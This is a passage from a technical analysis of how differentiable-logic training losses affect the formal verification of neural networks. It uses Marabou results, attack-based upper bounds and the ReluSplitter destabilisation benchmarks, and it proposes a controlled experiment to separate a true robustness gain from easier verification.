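| | Passes own attack | Passes QLL attack | Verifier's upper bound |
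|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing/footwear: DL2 | 99.8% | 61.8% | 67.6% |
| Clothing/footwear: STL | 99.8% | 56.2% | 60.8% |
| Clothing/footwear: QLL | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.2% |
| MNIST strong robustness: DL2 | 100.0% | 62.7% | 53.4% |
| MNIST classification robustness: DL2 | 70.4% | 23.1% | 36.8% |
| MNIST classification robustness: STL | 68.5% | 8.2% | 4.0% |
| MNIST classification robustness: Gödel | 94.7% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

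An attack that uses the training loss can be almost useless. The Gödel network passes its own attack on 94.7% of images, but the property holds for at most 0.4% of the queries given to Marabou. For DL2, the cut-off is a likely cause.

Using the QLL attack as the upper bound for DL2 raises QLL's guaranteed lead from 19.6 points to 25.4 on the clothing property and from 9.2 to 22.9 on classification robustness. These figures are approximate because Marabou checked only a random subset of the test images. The attack doesn't help on strong robustness, since Marabou had refuted more DL2 queries than the attack did. The best upper bound comes from running Marabou and the attack on the same images and counting an image as falsified if either finds a counterexample.

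A stronger attack also changes one of the paper's conclusions. Flinkow and colleagues observe that attack accuracy and verified rate are closer together for QLL than for the other logics. On the clothing property, the difference for DL2 is 68.8 points under its own attack but 30.8 under the QLL attack, so a weak attack caused more than half of the original difference. QLL's difference is still smaller, at 11.8 points.

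More verification time would narrow the range further. If each network was tested on 100 images, DL2's five seeds produced 183 timeouts on the clothing property. Rerunning these cases for ten minutes each would take at most 31 hours on one machine, much less than the nearly nine days Flinkow and colleagues spent on verification. If the property turned out to be false in all 183 cases, the whole 56.2-point lead would be guaranteed.

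### Why a real gain may not come from the logic

The bounds show how much more often a property holds, but not which part of the training was responsible. The baseline networks trained only on unmodified images, while the logic networks also trained on the worst inputs that a gradient search could find. A comparison with the baseline therefore measures the combined effect of the logical formula and the adversarial search. Flinkow and colleagues used the same design in their 2025 framework.

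Adversarial training alone can make a network both more robust and easier to verify. The missing control is a network trained with the ordinary prediction loss on worst-case inputs, using the same number of search steps to find them. It would probably do well on classification robustness, the property that ordinary adversarial training targets, and I expect it would reproduce a good part of the 46 points that QLL gained there.

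Comparisons between logics are better controlled, because all the logic networks had the same number of search steps and the same rule for balancing the losses. But each network's search used its own logic's loss to find counterexamples, so the DL2 networks may have trained on weaker ones. One test would be to train a network using the QLL loss to find the worst inputs and the DL2 loss to update the weights. If this network performs about as well as the QLL networks, QLL's advantage comes mostly from the search.

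The best evidence for QLL's version of "and" is its lead over STL on the clothing property. Neither loss has a cut-off, and at least 26.4 points of the lead are real. The two losses are identical for strong robustness, so that property provides no such evidence.

All the networks, including the baseline, were trained with the same weight decay, so it can't explain the differences between them on its own. But it may have affected some losses more than others. For instance, a loss that always rewards higher scores tends to increase the weights, while decay limits their growth. The balancing factor was also fixed at 0.5 for every logic, which may suit QLL better than DL2.

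Of the clothing queries that Marabou did not refute in Flinkow and colleagues' experiments, it proved 88% for QLL and only 46% for DL2. The DL2 networks might be harder to verify, or the property might be false for many of the queries that timed out, with counterexamples that are hard to find. Similar numbers of unstable ReLUs in the QLL and DL2 networks would make the second explanation more likely, but Flinkow and colleagues did not report these numbers.

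Earlier work doesn't fill these gaps. According to Flinkow and colleagues, the QLL study takes its three measures from a 2022 paper by Casadio and colleagues: the share of test inputs for which the property holds everywhere in the box, attack accuracy, and the share of randomly sampled points that satisfy the property. None of these definitions allows for a verifier that times out, so a study that follows them could report a lower bound as if it were the true share. The "unknown" column in the 2026 study is an important improvement. Random sampling is even less reliable than an attack. For the baseline networks, 99.9% of random points satisfied the clothing property, but the property held throughout at most 20.8% of the boxes.

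Slusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification*, compare logics by their mathematical properties and train no networks. One property is shadow-lifting, which means that making one part of an "and" more true always makes the whole more true. DL2, STL and QLL all have it, so it can't explain the large differences between them. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, argue that experiments can't give a clear, principled answer about which logic is suitable, and they study the logics formally with a proof assistant. This helps find errors in a translation, but the effect on verification still has to be measured on trained networks.

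### Making verification harder without changing the function

The cleanest way to measure the effect of ease is with ReluSplitter, the benchmark tool that destabilises ReLUs without changing a network's outputs. Li and Nguyen (2025), in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, describe how it replaces a stable ReLU with three others. Let z be the pre-activation, with bounds l and u, and choose a number τ between them. In the simplest version, the replacement is

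a = ReLU(z − τ), b = ReLU(τ − z), output = ReLU(a − b + τ)

If z is above τ, then a = z − τ and b = 0. If z is below τ, then a = 0 and b = τ − z. Either way a − b + τ = z, so the output is still ReLU(z). But z − τ and τ − z both change sign within the region, so a and b are unstable.

In Li and Nguyen's example, z runs from 3 to 7 and τ is 4.5, so the inputs to the two new ReLUs run from −1.5 to 2.5 and from −2.5 to 1.5. The network had two unstable ReLUs and now has four, so the possible on/off patterns rise from 4 to 16. This increase somewhat overstates the added difficulty, because the new ReLUs, a and b, are never on at the same time. A verifier that splits on one can determine the other's state if it uses the new constraint.

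The replacement also makes the network larger, which could by itself slow the verifier. Li and Nguyen therefore built a second version of each network with the same number of added ReLUs but no added instability. This version splits z into two positive fractions, such as 0.3z and 0.7z, passes each through a ReLU and adds the results. Both new ReLUs switch exactly where the original did, so they are stable whenever the original was.

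They tested both versions on queries that each verifier had already solved on the original network and allowed three times the original time limit. These are the results for 41 queries on fully connected MNIST networks, where the original limit was 120 seconds. A time of 1.00 means no change.

| | Larger but still stable: median time | Destabilised: median time | Destabilised: mean time | Destabilised: timeouts |
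|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1.07 | 1.10 | 12.6 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | 1.07 | 1.29 | 6.4 | 0 |
| nnenum | 1.58 | 4.73 | 7.5 | 1 |
| Marabou | 0.78 | 1.72 | 6.6 | 13 |

Size alone made little difference, except for nnenum. Instability slowed most queries slightly but some greatly, so the means are far above the medians. α,β-CROWN took nearly 150 times as long on its worst query. The true slowdowns may be larger, because timeouts cap the measured times.

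The Marabou result matters most for the QLL study, which relied on the same verifier. Marabou went from deciding all 41 queries to deciding 28, a drop of 32 percentage points, although the truth of every property was unchanged. Differences in ease of verification can therefore have an effect about as large as DL2's unknown share of 36.6%. This doesn't show that ease of verification explains the DL2 timeouts, since Li and Nguyen destabilised ReLUs on purpose, but its effect could be large enough to matter.

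On ACAS Xu, where a verifier can split the five inputs instead of the ReLUs, destabilising them had much less effect. α,β-CROWN was no slower on average, and Marabou took 2.8 times as long.

Longer time limits did not always help. Li and Nguyen took 55 destabilised queries that had timed out on convolutional and residual networks and reran them with a 20-minute limit. Only seven finished, although the verifier had solved the original versions of all 55 within two minutes. So a verified rate can stop rising as the time limit grows and still be below the true share.

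The same method could be used to calibrate a logic-loss study. If a QLL network has fewer unstable ReLUs than a DL2 network, one could add unstable ReLUs to the QLL network until the numbers match and then verify it again. If its verified rate barely changes, the difference in unstable ReLUs probably explains little of QLL's lead. If the rate falls to DL2's level, easier verification could explain all of the lead beyond the guaranteed part. The match would be imperfect, because the added ReLUs come in linked pairs and may loosen the bounds differently from ReLUs that became unstable during training. The larger but stable version would again control for size.

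Such tests also expose faults in the verifiers. nnenum sometimes crashed on destabilised networks, and α,β-CROWN timed out on some of the larger but stable networks even though it solved both the original and the destabilised versions. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* also tests verifiers, using queries whose correct answers are known in advance, and reports a bug and several numerical tolerance problems in popular verifiers. A gain that appears with only one verifier could therefore be a quirk of that tool.

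### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better experiment would train four groups of networks, with only a logic loss, only a stability penalty, both, or neither. All four would use adversarial training with the same region, number of search steps and weight decay. They should also train on worst inputs found with the same loss, to keep the quality of the search equal. A fifth group without adversarial training would show how much the search contributes.

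The stability penalty is useful here because it removes timeouts. Suppose the verifier proves a share p of the queries for which the property is true, so that V = T × p. Without the logic loss, let T be 60%, and let p be 50% without the penalty and 95% with it. For simplicity, assume that the penalty doesn't affect T and that the verifier refutes every false property, so V + U equals T. The table shows what happens when the logic loss is added, if it raises T to 80%, raises p to 80% where there is no penalty, or does nothing beyond adversarial training:

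| Effect of the logic loss | Verified rate, no penalty | Verified rate, with penalty | V + U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property true more often | 30% → 40% | 57% → 76% | 60% → 80% |
| Verification easier | 30% → 48% | 57% → 57% | 60% → 60% |
| None | 30% → 30% | 57% → 57% | 60% → 60% |

Without the penalty, 18 points of the gain come from easier verification and 10 from the property holding more often. Adding the penalty removes the gain from easier verification and raises the other to 19 points. If the logic loss has both effects, the gain measured with the penalty is the better estimate of how much more often the loss makes the property hold.

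In practice, verifiers also leave some false properties undecided. Making verification easier then changes some unknown verdicts to falsified, so V + U falls or stays the same while the verified rate rises. A logic loss that makes the property true more often should instead lower the falsified share and so raise V + U.

The penalty might also lower T, especially if it is strong enough to reduce accuracy or if it conflicts with the logic loss. Choosing the penalty's weight on validation data so that accuracy stays the same would reduce this risk. Comparing falsified shares with and without the penalty would show whether any problem remains.

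Varying the time limit provides another check. If the logic loss only makes verification easier, its lead should shrink as the limit rises from, say, 10 seconds to an hour, because the verifier has time to finish more queries on the slower networks. If the loss makes the property true more often, the lead should settle near the true gain. Running each query once at the longest limit and recording when it finishes gives the results for all the shorter limits, provided the tool's strategy doesn't depend on the limit. The 20-minute runs showed that a persistent lead doesn't prove a true gain, so the bounds should be calculated at every limit.

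Marabou, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT would make a good set of verifiers because they search in different ways. A gain should appear with all three if training made more of the properties true, but it may depend on the tool if training only made them easier to verify. Combining the three tools' verdicts also leaves fewer queries unknown than any single tool does. A query counts as verified if any tool proves it, and as falsified if any tool finds a counterexample that is confirmed by running the network. If two tools disagree about whether a property holds, there is an error.

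Five seeds would be too few if the results vary as much as DL2's did. With a standard deviation of 20 points in each group, the difference between two groups has a standard error of 12.6 points for five seeds and 6.3 for twenty. Testing whether the gain changes when the penalty is on means comparing two such differences, which raises the standard error to about 9 points for twenty seeds. Twenty seeds would be enough to detect the 18-point change in the second row of the table, but detecting the 9-point change in the first row would require many more seeds or less variable training.
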